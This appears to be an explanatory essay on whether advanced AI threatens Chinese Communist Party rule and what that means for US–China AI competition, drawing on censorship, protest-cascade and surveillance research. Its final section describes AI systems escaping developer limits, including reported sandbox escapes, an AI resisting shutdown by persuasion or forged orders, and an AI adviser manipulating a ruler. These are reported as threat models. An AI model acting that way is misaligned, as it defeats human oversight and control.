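# Do authoritarian governments see advanced AI as a threat to their own rule, and what follows for US-China competition?

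## The question and the terms it depends on

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat its development as a contest. China is a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) rules the country and has authority over the government. Some people who work on AI policy argue that China's leaders will be careful with advanced AI because it could remove the Party from power, and that this fear gives the two governments something to agree on.

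In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a conversation in which Elon Musk told Chinese officials that if anyone built an AI that matched the human mind, a superintelligence would end up controlling China instead of the Party. Tegmark says some of the officials hadn't thought about that, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. He concludes that China's leaders would have a reason not to build such a system even if the United States didn't exist.

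The story is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and the regulations weren't China's first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that China's first pair of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, came before ChatGPT's debut in late 2022. But Tegmark's reasoning could be right even if Musk's warning changed nothing.

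Much American policy depends on whether this claim is right. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out an argument common among people who worry about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. If China's leaders have a selfish reason to slow down, the premise that China won't is false and the conclusion no longer follows. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US laboratory Anthropic, reasons similarly in a passage that opens *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian). He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. By using the word "unpaced", he assumes that the Chinese side would not be slowing down too.

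### The four links

Spelled out, the hopeful argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Advanced AI endangers the Party's hold on power.
2. China's leaders believe that it does.
3. The belief makes them hold back.
4. Their holding back makes agreements with the United States possible.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. AI may not endanger the Party, or may help it more than it hurts. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes a Party that has kept control while fostering innovation, which few observers expected twenty years ago. Or the danger may be real, but the leaders may be focused on other risks. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risk in September 2026 that put social stability first and did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks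 different from China*.

Leaders may also believe in the danger and build advanced AI anyway. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* accepts that the Party might not be able to control a superintelligence, but still concludes that Beijing has to compete because the Americans and others are competing too. The engineers in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) are less worried. The apocalypse seems distant to them because they trail the American laboratories, and they see no reason to stop while the Americans keep refining their models.

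Finally, restraint at home need not lead to any agreement abroad. A government can censor its own chatbots without asking anything of a foreign power or offering it anything. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments had a new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow anything down, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

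Suppose each of the four links has a 70 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, but it illustrates how an argument can be probably wrong even though each of its four claims seems likely.

If the chain breaks, the two governments could still agree, but fear for the regime wouldn't be the reason. In ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, lists several risks that could harm both countries, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Officials could cooperate on those risks without considering the Party's survival.

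### What "existential threat" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "existential threat." In American discussions of AI, it usually means a threat to humanity, either extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some Chinese scientists use the idea in the same way. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from MIRI, an institute that campaigns on this danger, includes a briefing to the UN Security Council in which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that AI could cause human extinction. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton visited Shanghai in 2025, he made a case for cooperation on this kind of threat that does not depend on how a country chooses its rulers. He told Yicai Global, in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that no country wants AI to take over from people,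 so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly share it.

A threat to the country is different from a threat to the government's rule. Foreign hackers might use AI to shut down China's banks or power supply, or China might fall so far behind in AI that it has to live on American terms. Two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, worry about falling behind. Arcesati and Creemers report in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that the two expect a world of AI haves and have-nots in which AI leadership helps the United States keep its dominance. Someone with that fear wants China to develop more AI sooner.

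The four-link chain requires a different kind of threat, one to the rulers' hold on power. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese policymakers currently worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and, at the extreme, a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. A *regime-threatening effect* is any effect of AI that makes the present rulers more likely to lose power, whether or not it harms the country. A movement that toppled the Party would count whether it left most Chinese people better or worse off.

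An AI that wiped out humanity would take the Party with it, so every threat to humanity is also a threat to the rulers. But a banned video of Tiananmen Square can threaten the Party's rule without endangering humanity. Evidence that Chinese officials fear for the Party's rule therefore does not show that they fear a machine takeover. A government afraid of rumours can filter its chatbots and keep building more capable models at full speed. Only the fear of a takeover gives it a reason to limit how capable the models become. Musk's warning combined the two fears, with the Party losing power because no human holds it any more.

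### Political security and *anquan*

The Party uses the term *political security* for the safety of its leadership and of the socialist system, and ranks it first among its security goals. The term has been part of official discussion of AI for some years. In May 2023 Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chaired a meeting whose published statement warned of the risks of AI and called for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China*. Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden, sees the same ranking in the policy papers he analysed with Arcesati, where managing risk is a first priority, above all risk to "regime integrity".

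The Party uses a related term, *hostile forces*, for foreign governments and domestic opponents that it says are working against its rule. An official who warns about hostile forces using AI is worried about the people using it, and assumes the AI will do what they tell it.

Translation adds a further difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and English translators have to pick one. An example comes from the Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024, a blueprint for economic and social policy that its leaders issue about once every five years. The official English version of one clause calls for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". If these translations used "security" instead, English readers would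 think of hackers stealing models, or of censors keeping forbidden opinions out of chatbots.

The word alone doesn't show which reading is right, so Sheehan looks at the clause's context. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while the document mentions AI-generated content separately in another part. Sheehan infers that the Party had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. That seems a fair reading, though it doesn't identify the dangers. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A later opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did call for research into "frontier safety technology".

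A translator's choice of "safety" or "security" can mislead readers about a text's subject. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft Chinese standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "safety" in its title but is mostly about stopping chatbots from producing content that the Party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power. DigiChina's translators chose "security" for *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), but the text soon turns to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which papers on network security don't usually discuss.

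### Who decides in China

Several bodies form the views attributed to "Beijing." The Politburo, the Party's top leadership under Xi, sets the overall direction, and scientists can reach it. Wen Gao, the head of a major Chinese AI laboratory, led its study session on AI in 2018. According to Sheehan, Gao later co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. Gao and the co-authors argued that the result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan adds that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, while company executives have less.

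The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has taken the lead on AI rules and standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why so many of those rules concern what a chatbot may say. The Ministry of State Security, Chen's ministry, handles espionage and counter-espionage, so he can be expected to write about enemies. Other ministries and advisers also compete for influence, and LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) calls Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested" despite the national government's weight. A warning from one of these bodies may therefore reflect its job as much as any view the whole leadership shares.

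### Terms for the technology

A *frontier model* is an AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. This makes political control harder, because a censor can order a company to change its online chatbot but can't make it change the copies on other people's computers.

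*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The difference matters here because a company can expect AGI but doubt superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) shares the impression that Chinese AI companies hold roughly this view. A company that expects only AGI may see less to fear.

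In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). So an American official who talks about "super intelligence chips" means ordinary AI chips.

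*Loss of control* (in Chinese, *shikong*) is a situation in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. This is narrower than the Party losing control of events. If a dissident uses an open-weight model to write leaflets, the Party may have a problem, but the model is doing what its user wants. The Chinese word for "controllable" can also be misread. For years senior Party leaders have said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan reads the phrase, in its context, as being about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than whether the systems themselves would behave as intended.

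### The competition in December 2026

American laboratories lead Chinese ones. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but they trail the frontier. The research group Epoch AI put China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap may be growing towards nine. Rankings change quickly. An earlier Kimi model ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Chan and Castillo's *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* (2026). China's main disadvantage is its limited access to advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones since 2022, and Chinese companies have coped partly by renting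 computing power abroad and partly by smuggling chips. Renting supplies nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggling another fifth, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the renting. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, explained in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has already said that training of its models will slow. The shortage may ease, however, as the bank UBS estimates that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in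 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

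## How AI can weaken or strengthen authoritarian rule over society

The first step in the argument holds only if AI makes the Party more likely to lose power. AI could do that by helping Chinese citizens who dislike the Party find one another and act together. The Party already spends heavily to prevent this. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that in 2019 China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance", the official phrase for keeping public order, compared with an official military budget of 1,189.9 billion yuan. Police and censors want to know who is angry and who might act on it, and they try to stop citizens from learning the same things about each other.

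### Hidden discontent and sudden revolutions

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran asked why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, promised victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, aides were still looking for somewhere Khomeini could live once his permission to stay in France expired. Lenin also failed to foresee how soon revolution would come to Russia. In early 1917, he told a Swiss audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see it.

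Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide their views as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, people choose which side to take in public by weighing the discomfort of pretending against the reward or punishment for taking each side, which depends on how many others are on it. They ignore their own effect on who governs because it is tiny.

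Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of the public that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for belonging to the opposition and f is the reward for belonging to the government's camp. Each grows with the size of its camp. N is the comfort of being honest, which grows as a person's public stance gets closer to their private view. The people who dislike the government most switch first. When *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder grievances start to switch too.

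Kuran's *Now out of Never* later applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The University of Rochester's *COU 4* teaches a simpler version, in which each person has a single threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

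If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, that person would join the first protester. Those two would be enough for the other person with a threshold of 2 to join, and those three would be enough for the next person. The protest would grow by one person at a time until all ten had joined.

Public opinion has barely changed, since nine of the ten people feel as they did before and the tenth is only slightly bolder. A ruler watching the street beforehand would have seen one protester and concluded that there was no threat. Most of the protesters would have been surprised too, because none of them could see the others' thresholds.

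By the same arithmetic, a government that knows whom to look for can stop a protest with little effort. All ten people in the example would have joined, but if the police arrest the one with a threshold of 0, nobody starts. If they instead frighten the person with a threshold of 4 into waiting for five others, the protest stops at four people. The Party came to power in a revolution, and Kuran adds that such governments tend to be especially repressive because their leaders remember how fast support for their predecessors collapsed.

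The model leaves out a lot. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that commentators who applied theories of this kind to the Arab Spring overlooked important things. Real people don't have a fixed threshold for joining a protest, and a crowd that everyone has joined may still have to face an army. So we can't use the example to judge whether the Party is in danger, but it does explain why the Party might worry about small events and why a long period of calm wouldn't reassure it.

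### What Chinese censors remove

If Kuran is right, censors should worry less about complaints than about people learning that others are ready to act. Announcing a march, unlike insulting an official, changes people's estimates of how many others will turn out. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested something close to this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*. They built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which posts were later removed. Across 85 topic areas, posts that criticised the state, its leaders or its policies, even viciously, were no more likely to be removed than other posts. The censors targeted posts that encouraged or spread collective action, whatever those posts said about the government.

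According to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, censors removed about 80 percent of posts about collective action events and about 10 percent of posts on other topics. During those events, they removed posts that supported the state at about the same rate as posts that criticised it. This suggests they were trying to keep people from hearing about the events at all, rather than protecting the government's reputation.

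The study by King and colleagues is now old, and Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined its conclusion in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. Some recent censorship also seems meant more to protect the leader's dignity. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a private joke about Xi and immortality. The joke had nothing to do with organising, but the colleague never received it, and a second user who tried the same phrase got the same result. One anecdote can't overturn a study of millions of posts, but it suggests that the tolerance King and colleagues found has limits, at least where Xi is concerned.

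### How AI could loosen the Party's control

The most familiar worry is that chatbots will give answers the Party hasn't approved. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex describes optimists who think tools like ChatGPT and Claude are hard to censor and so might undermine dictatorships. The Wall Street Journal ran an editorial headlined "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism." A censor can remove pages from a search engine's results, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the censor has to anticipate every way of asking a question.

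Kuran's model suggests that learning censored facts from chatbots matters less than it seems to. Someone who learns about the Tiananmen killings from a chatbot may come to dislike the Party more, which raises *x*. But the conversation is private and doesn't reveal what the neighbours think, so *S* doesn't change. Many people could become privately disillusioned while the country stayed quiet. It would be more fragile, though, because more people would be close to their thresholds when a later shock came. A chatbot that helped someone plan a march or write to a thousand strangers would be a more immediate problem.

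Authoritarian governments can also influence chatbots built in democracies. Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that developers in democracies train their models on text from all over the world, including text that Chinese censors and propagandists have shaped. A foreign chatbot may therefore repeat some of the Party's views to users in China and elsewhere.

The policymakers also worry about fake videos of leaders. These threaten the Party more directly, because a fake can change everyone's expectations at once. For example, a convincing video of a general announcing that the army won't fire on crowds would raise *S* for anyone who believed it. People would only have to believe it for an evening, because they would already be in the street by the time the government proved it false.

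Such a video would still have to reach people. The microphone recording of Xi and Putin was genuine, and it spread quickly on foreign platforms after Beijing asked media organisations to withdraw it. Inside China, discussion of "150 years old" briefly surged before censors suppressed it. They could presumably do the same to a fake. The argument that fakes threaten the regime depends on one getting through at a bad moment, such as a succession struggle or a lost battle, and that scenario is still hypothetical.

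### AI, jobs and unrest

Unemployment, unlike a leaked video, can give millions of people a grievance at once. China's job market for young people is already weak. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk puts youth unemployment at close to 17 percent. The essay traces the problem largely to the rapid expansion of universities from 1999, which produced more graduates than suitable jobs, so the figure isn't a measure of AI's effect.

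The Chinese public still seems optimistic about AI. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which the essay cites, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. A 2025 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG found that 88 percent of Chinese respondents intentionally use AI at work, compared with 48 percent of Americans.

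According to the essay, these answers probably do not show enthusiasm. It describes a "last bus" mentality, a phrase from the anthropologist Xiang Biao, in which people rush to every new technology because they believe nobody will help those who miss it. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent on their phones. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI might well tell a pollster that AI is useful and important. Kuran would add that people in a one-party state have a reason to give the approved answer, which is favourable to AI.

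The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power through worse job losses. In the late 1990s the government closed or restructured much of state industry, and more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In the north-eastern province of Liaoning, nearly 1,700 people were losing their jobs each day. One industrial district of its capital, Shenyang, had 300,000 industrial workers, and half of them were laid off. These workers lost more than wages, because their employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools.

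The government responded by opening re-employment centres that paid living allowances, offering tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers, and introducing a minimum income for city residents. Often the money was too little or never arrived. The essay gives more weight to how people explained the layoffs. Officials presented the restructuring as an unavoidable stage of history, and many people came to believe that only lazy or useless workers had lost their jobs, which left unemployed people who blamed themselves with no reason to protest against the government.

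Officials talk about AI in similar terms, urging people to seize new opportunities and move with the times. An official explainer on the Party's 2024 plenum did list jobs among the risks of AI, but that is far from a programme to address the problem.

The approach of the 1990s may not work again. The economy of the Pearl River Delta grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, so people who lost their jobs could see somewhere to move for work. Growth is slower now. The layoffs of the 1990s also fell mostly on middle-aged factory workers in one region, while AI could displace educated young people in every large city, who are better placed to organise. But the 1990s are the closest precedent available, and they are evidence against any simple claim that mass unemployment brings down the Party.

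### Bad information at the top

AI could also harm a regime by misinforming its leaders. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari was "usefully wrong" to argue in 2018 that AI would suit dictatorships. Harari argued that trying to gather all information and power in one place was the great weakness of twentieth-century authoritarian governments, and that machine learning would turn it into a strength by making sense of the data.

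In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) accept that AI appeals to authoritarian rulers because it seems to tell them what their subjects want without the political risks of open debate and elections. But they argue that democracies are better at finding the errors that every such system contains. If a hiring algorithm in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of the group can protest and have some chance of redress. In an authoritarian country, the people who notice an error may not dare to mention it, so the leaders never find out.

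These errors can then compound. Suppose officials decide that a housing policy is popular, and censors delete complaints about it. An AI system that learns from the remaining posts will rate public opinion as favorable. Officials extend the policy, which produces more complaints, and the censors delete those too. Each time this happens, leaders become more confident that the policy is popular, even though they know less about what the public thinks.

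King and colleagues' finding weakens this argument somewhat. If censors leave most criticism online, the data available to train AI still includes many honest complaints. It lacks material about collective action and whatever people are too afraid to write. The government might therefore learn accurately that people dislike their housing but not that they are about to protest.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang calls the underlying difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". Citizens under repression censor themselves or use coded language, so the data they produce contain less useful information, and an AI trained on those data performs worse. Yang tested the idea with an experiment on censorship data from China. An earlier summary of the work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the more censorship and repression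 there had been, the less accurately the AI censored. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think and failures of censorship are most damaging to the government.

More data didn't easily solve the problem, though data from freer countries helped. Yang and Roberts also say that repressive AI benefits from what people write in democracies. Law is more doubtful about how much it benefits, because political posts on X or Facebook don't much resemble the puns and near-homophones that Chinese users invent to get past the filters. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so they don't give censors examples of this coded language.

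Law's best example of the limits of automated censorship is the protests against China's strict Covid measures, in which people held up blank sheets of paper that no filter had been trained to detect. But censors could add blank paper to the list the next day, so this kind of tactic works best the first time. Yang's result may also be becoming outdated. The experiment tested AI trained on Chinese examples to recognise forbidden content. Today's general models are trained on much of the internet before anyone trains them to censor, and they can often interpret a new pun from its context. Whether repression still degrades a censor built on such a model is an open question.

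Even a system with perfect data would make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that anyone who runs a predictive system has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the police act. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 1,000 are organising against the government. A sensitive system that catches 90 percent of the organisers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police visit all of them, they will make many new enemies. A less sensitive system might flag only about 10,000 innocent people but catch only half of the organisers, leaving 500 at large. The article says that rulers alternate between the two approaches, tightening control until the backlash grows and then abruptly loosening it, and it gives China as the example.

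*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a theory in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other even without AI. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they make worse decisions or fail to prevent them. An AI adviser could improve these decisions if it reported what officials are too frightened to say. It could also give flattering advice if those officials control what it learns from.

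### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens the Party comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study by four economists of the facial-recognition systems that Chinese police and other security agencies buy. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database compiled from news reports. They then matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

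They found that unrest leads local governments to buy the technology, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 episodes in a quarter, a large increase given that the average prefecture had between two and three. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

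Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to try to isolate the effect of unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or heavy rain affect whether people in a given place protest too, and there is no obvious way a thunderstorm would lead the police to buy software except by affecting protests. The weather-based estimate was larger, between about 0.35 and 0.38 of a standard deviation.

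It is harder to find out whether the systems work. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists asked instead whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI) + other terms

with every quantity in standard deviations from its average. Where the police own an average amount of AI, weather that favours protest raises unrest by 0.92. Where they own one standard deviation more, the effect is 0.92 − 0.23, or 0.69. The extra AI has removed a quarter of it. AI and cameras bought together cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

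They also looked for other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services didn't have the effect, which makes better local governance a less likely explanation. A history of past unrest didn't have the effect either. The result is still weaker than the one on purchases. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level or only at the looser 10 percent level, depending on which local conditions the economists controlled for. The amount of AI a place has bought is also not random, unlike the weather.

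The ten-person example helps explain this effect. Facial recognition cameras make it riskier to be among the first few people in the street, when there is no crowd to hide in. This raises the thresholds of potential early protesters, where an increase matters most.

The suppliers gained as well. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after winning their first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Around five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police work gives a firm access to enormous collections of face images, which it can use to improve its other products. The economists found no sign that rival firms suffered. They conclude that repression and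 innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes later unrest easier to suppress.

Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability is mainly due to AI. Their study also counts protests, and preventing a protest doesn't resolve the grievance behind it. They mention the political scientist Peter Lorentzen's argument that news of local protests helps the central government find out what local officials are hiding from it. If facial recognition keeps people from protesting, leaders lose some of that news, which could leave them safer in the short term but more likely to be caught by surprise a decade later.

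### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models are newer than facial recognition, and there is more evidence about how they are used than about the results. Law writes that the big Chinese platforms turned to automated moderation because human reviewers couldn't keep up with more than a billion internet users. Software now scans posts, pictures and videos as they appear, and people decide the ambiguous cases. The research group InterSecLab found a similar division of labour in leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports. The software flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts check the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

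Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, expects language models to take over more police work. Hangzhou has had a system called City Brain, built by the technology company Alibaba, since 2016. It can alert the police to a protest, show them which of their vehicles are nearby and suggest what to do. Weber thinks an AI agent could go further and telephone everyone who attended a protest to warn them about the next one, or conduct the interviews that the police euphemistically call "invitations to tea". An officer would still have to approve each action, but Weber suspects that most would soon click "confirm" without thinking. If they did, the rulers might no longer be in charge.

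Cost is the important part of the argument. Weber says that DeepSeek's January 2025 model was up to fifty times cheaper to run than OpenAI's comparable one. An interview takes up an officer's afternoon, so the police have had to choose whom to frighten. If a machine can make the calls for almost nothing, they can call all ten people instead of working out which one has the critical threshold.

But Law says it is still unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost of stability maintenance, and expects the system to come under strain if the economy slows while unrest grows. Beraja and colleagues did find that local police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Weber's article is a forecast and doesn't measure whether a warning call from a machine frightens people as much as a visit from an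 officer.

### Measured effects and argued ones

The measured effects mostly favour the Party. Its security agencies buy AI after unrest, the purchases appear to reduce later unrest, and the suppliers become more innovative. Yang's experiment is the main contrary measurement, but it shows that AI censors work less well than the Party might hope, not that AI endangers the Party. The spiral of delusion, the automated police interview, and the claims that chatbots, fakes or unemployment could cause protests are still arguments rather than measured effects.

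This difference arises partly because police contracts enter a database when they are signed, while an uprising that AI had helped to cause would produce data only afterwards. Kuran's cases suggest that the months before it would look calm. The lack of data showing a danger should therefore reassure the Party less than it would in a country where people say what they think.

Even so, the evidence from facial recognition gives the Party a reason to buy more AI. Any reason to hold back on developing frontier AI would have to be the danger that the Party loses control of it.

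## How AI could displace the rulers themselves

AI could also displace a ruler without a popular uprising. An AI system could escape human control, an AI adviser could come to steer the decisions of a ruler who relies on it, or someone inside the government could use AI to stage a coup.

### An AI system that escapes control

Geoffrey Hinton argues that engineers don't fully choose what an AI system will try to do, because it can derive other goals from the ones they give it. In One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (July 2025), he gives the example of a system told to get from Britain to North America, which will work out that it first has to get to an airport. Staying switched on and acquiring more computing power would help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system might pursue both even if nobody asked it to.

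The AI would then have to get past the limits its developers had set. Some current systems have done this on a small scale. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither system took power, but the second case shows that Chinese models can also get past limits set for them.

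Hinton gives two reasons why people might be unable to switch off an AI more intelligent than they are. It could persuade whoever is in charge of the switch not to use it, and it might also be able to interfere with the switch itself, since by then it could be assigning work to the data centres. A Party official would be no harder to persuade than an American official, and might be used to following orders from above, which an AI could forge.

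If all of this happened, the Party would lose power, but so would the US government and everyone else. An uncontrolled AI built in San Francisco would displace the Party as thoroughly as one built in Beijing, so the Party can't protect itself just by holding back its own companies.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has said that the threat of extinction is overhyped and a poor basis for policy. The American broadcaster PBS put her view to Hinton in an interview translated in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* ("China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Hinton replied by asking whom the public should trust, people who made sacrifices to leave AI companies and warn about the risks or people who profit from continuing. His reply gives a reason to listen to the warnings, but it doesn't show that an AI could complete every step of a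 takeover.

### An adviser that steers the ruler

Harari, who suggested in 2018 that AI would suit dictatorships, now also thinks it could be dangerous for dictators. In *Nexus* (2024), he calls them probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", though in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* he says it is extremely unlikely that a single computer will decide to kill everyone and take over the world.

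Harari points out in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that autocrats have traditionally had reason to fear the people around them. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, provincial governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat who knows this history trusts very few people. An AI adviser seems safer than a minister because it has no army and no relatives to promote, and it can also read more reports.

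The ruler therefore asks the AI adviser about more and more decisions. In time the adviser summarises the intelligence, ranks the candidates for promotion and drafts the list of policies the ruler chooses from. The ruler still signs every order, but sees only what the adviser has selected. If the ruler becomes suspicious, the usual threats of prison or execution don't work on software.

Harari compares this ruler to the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri in AD 26. Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, then came to control much of what Tiberius heard from Rome. An AI could gain the same position without escaping from a laboratory, just by making itself useful to one frightened ruler.

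Harari argues that democracies are less exposed than dictatorships because their power is spread out. An AI that learned to manipulate the American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In a dictatorship, the AI would only need to manipulate the dictator.

Harari's argument has some merit, but the history is less one-sided than he suggests. Crowds did bring down the Shah in 1979 and several communist governments in 1989. Tiberius also found Sejanus out and had him executed in AD 31. China is also a harder target than Tiberius's Rome, because its Politburo, ministries and army command all have their own sources of information. How much they protect Xi depends on whether anyone in them would dare tell him that his favourite adviser was misleading him.

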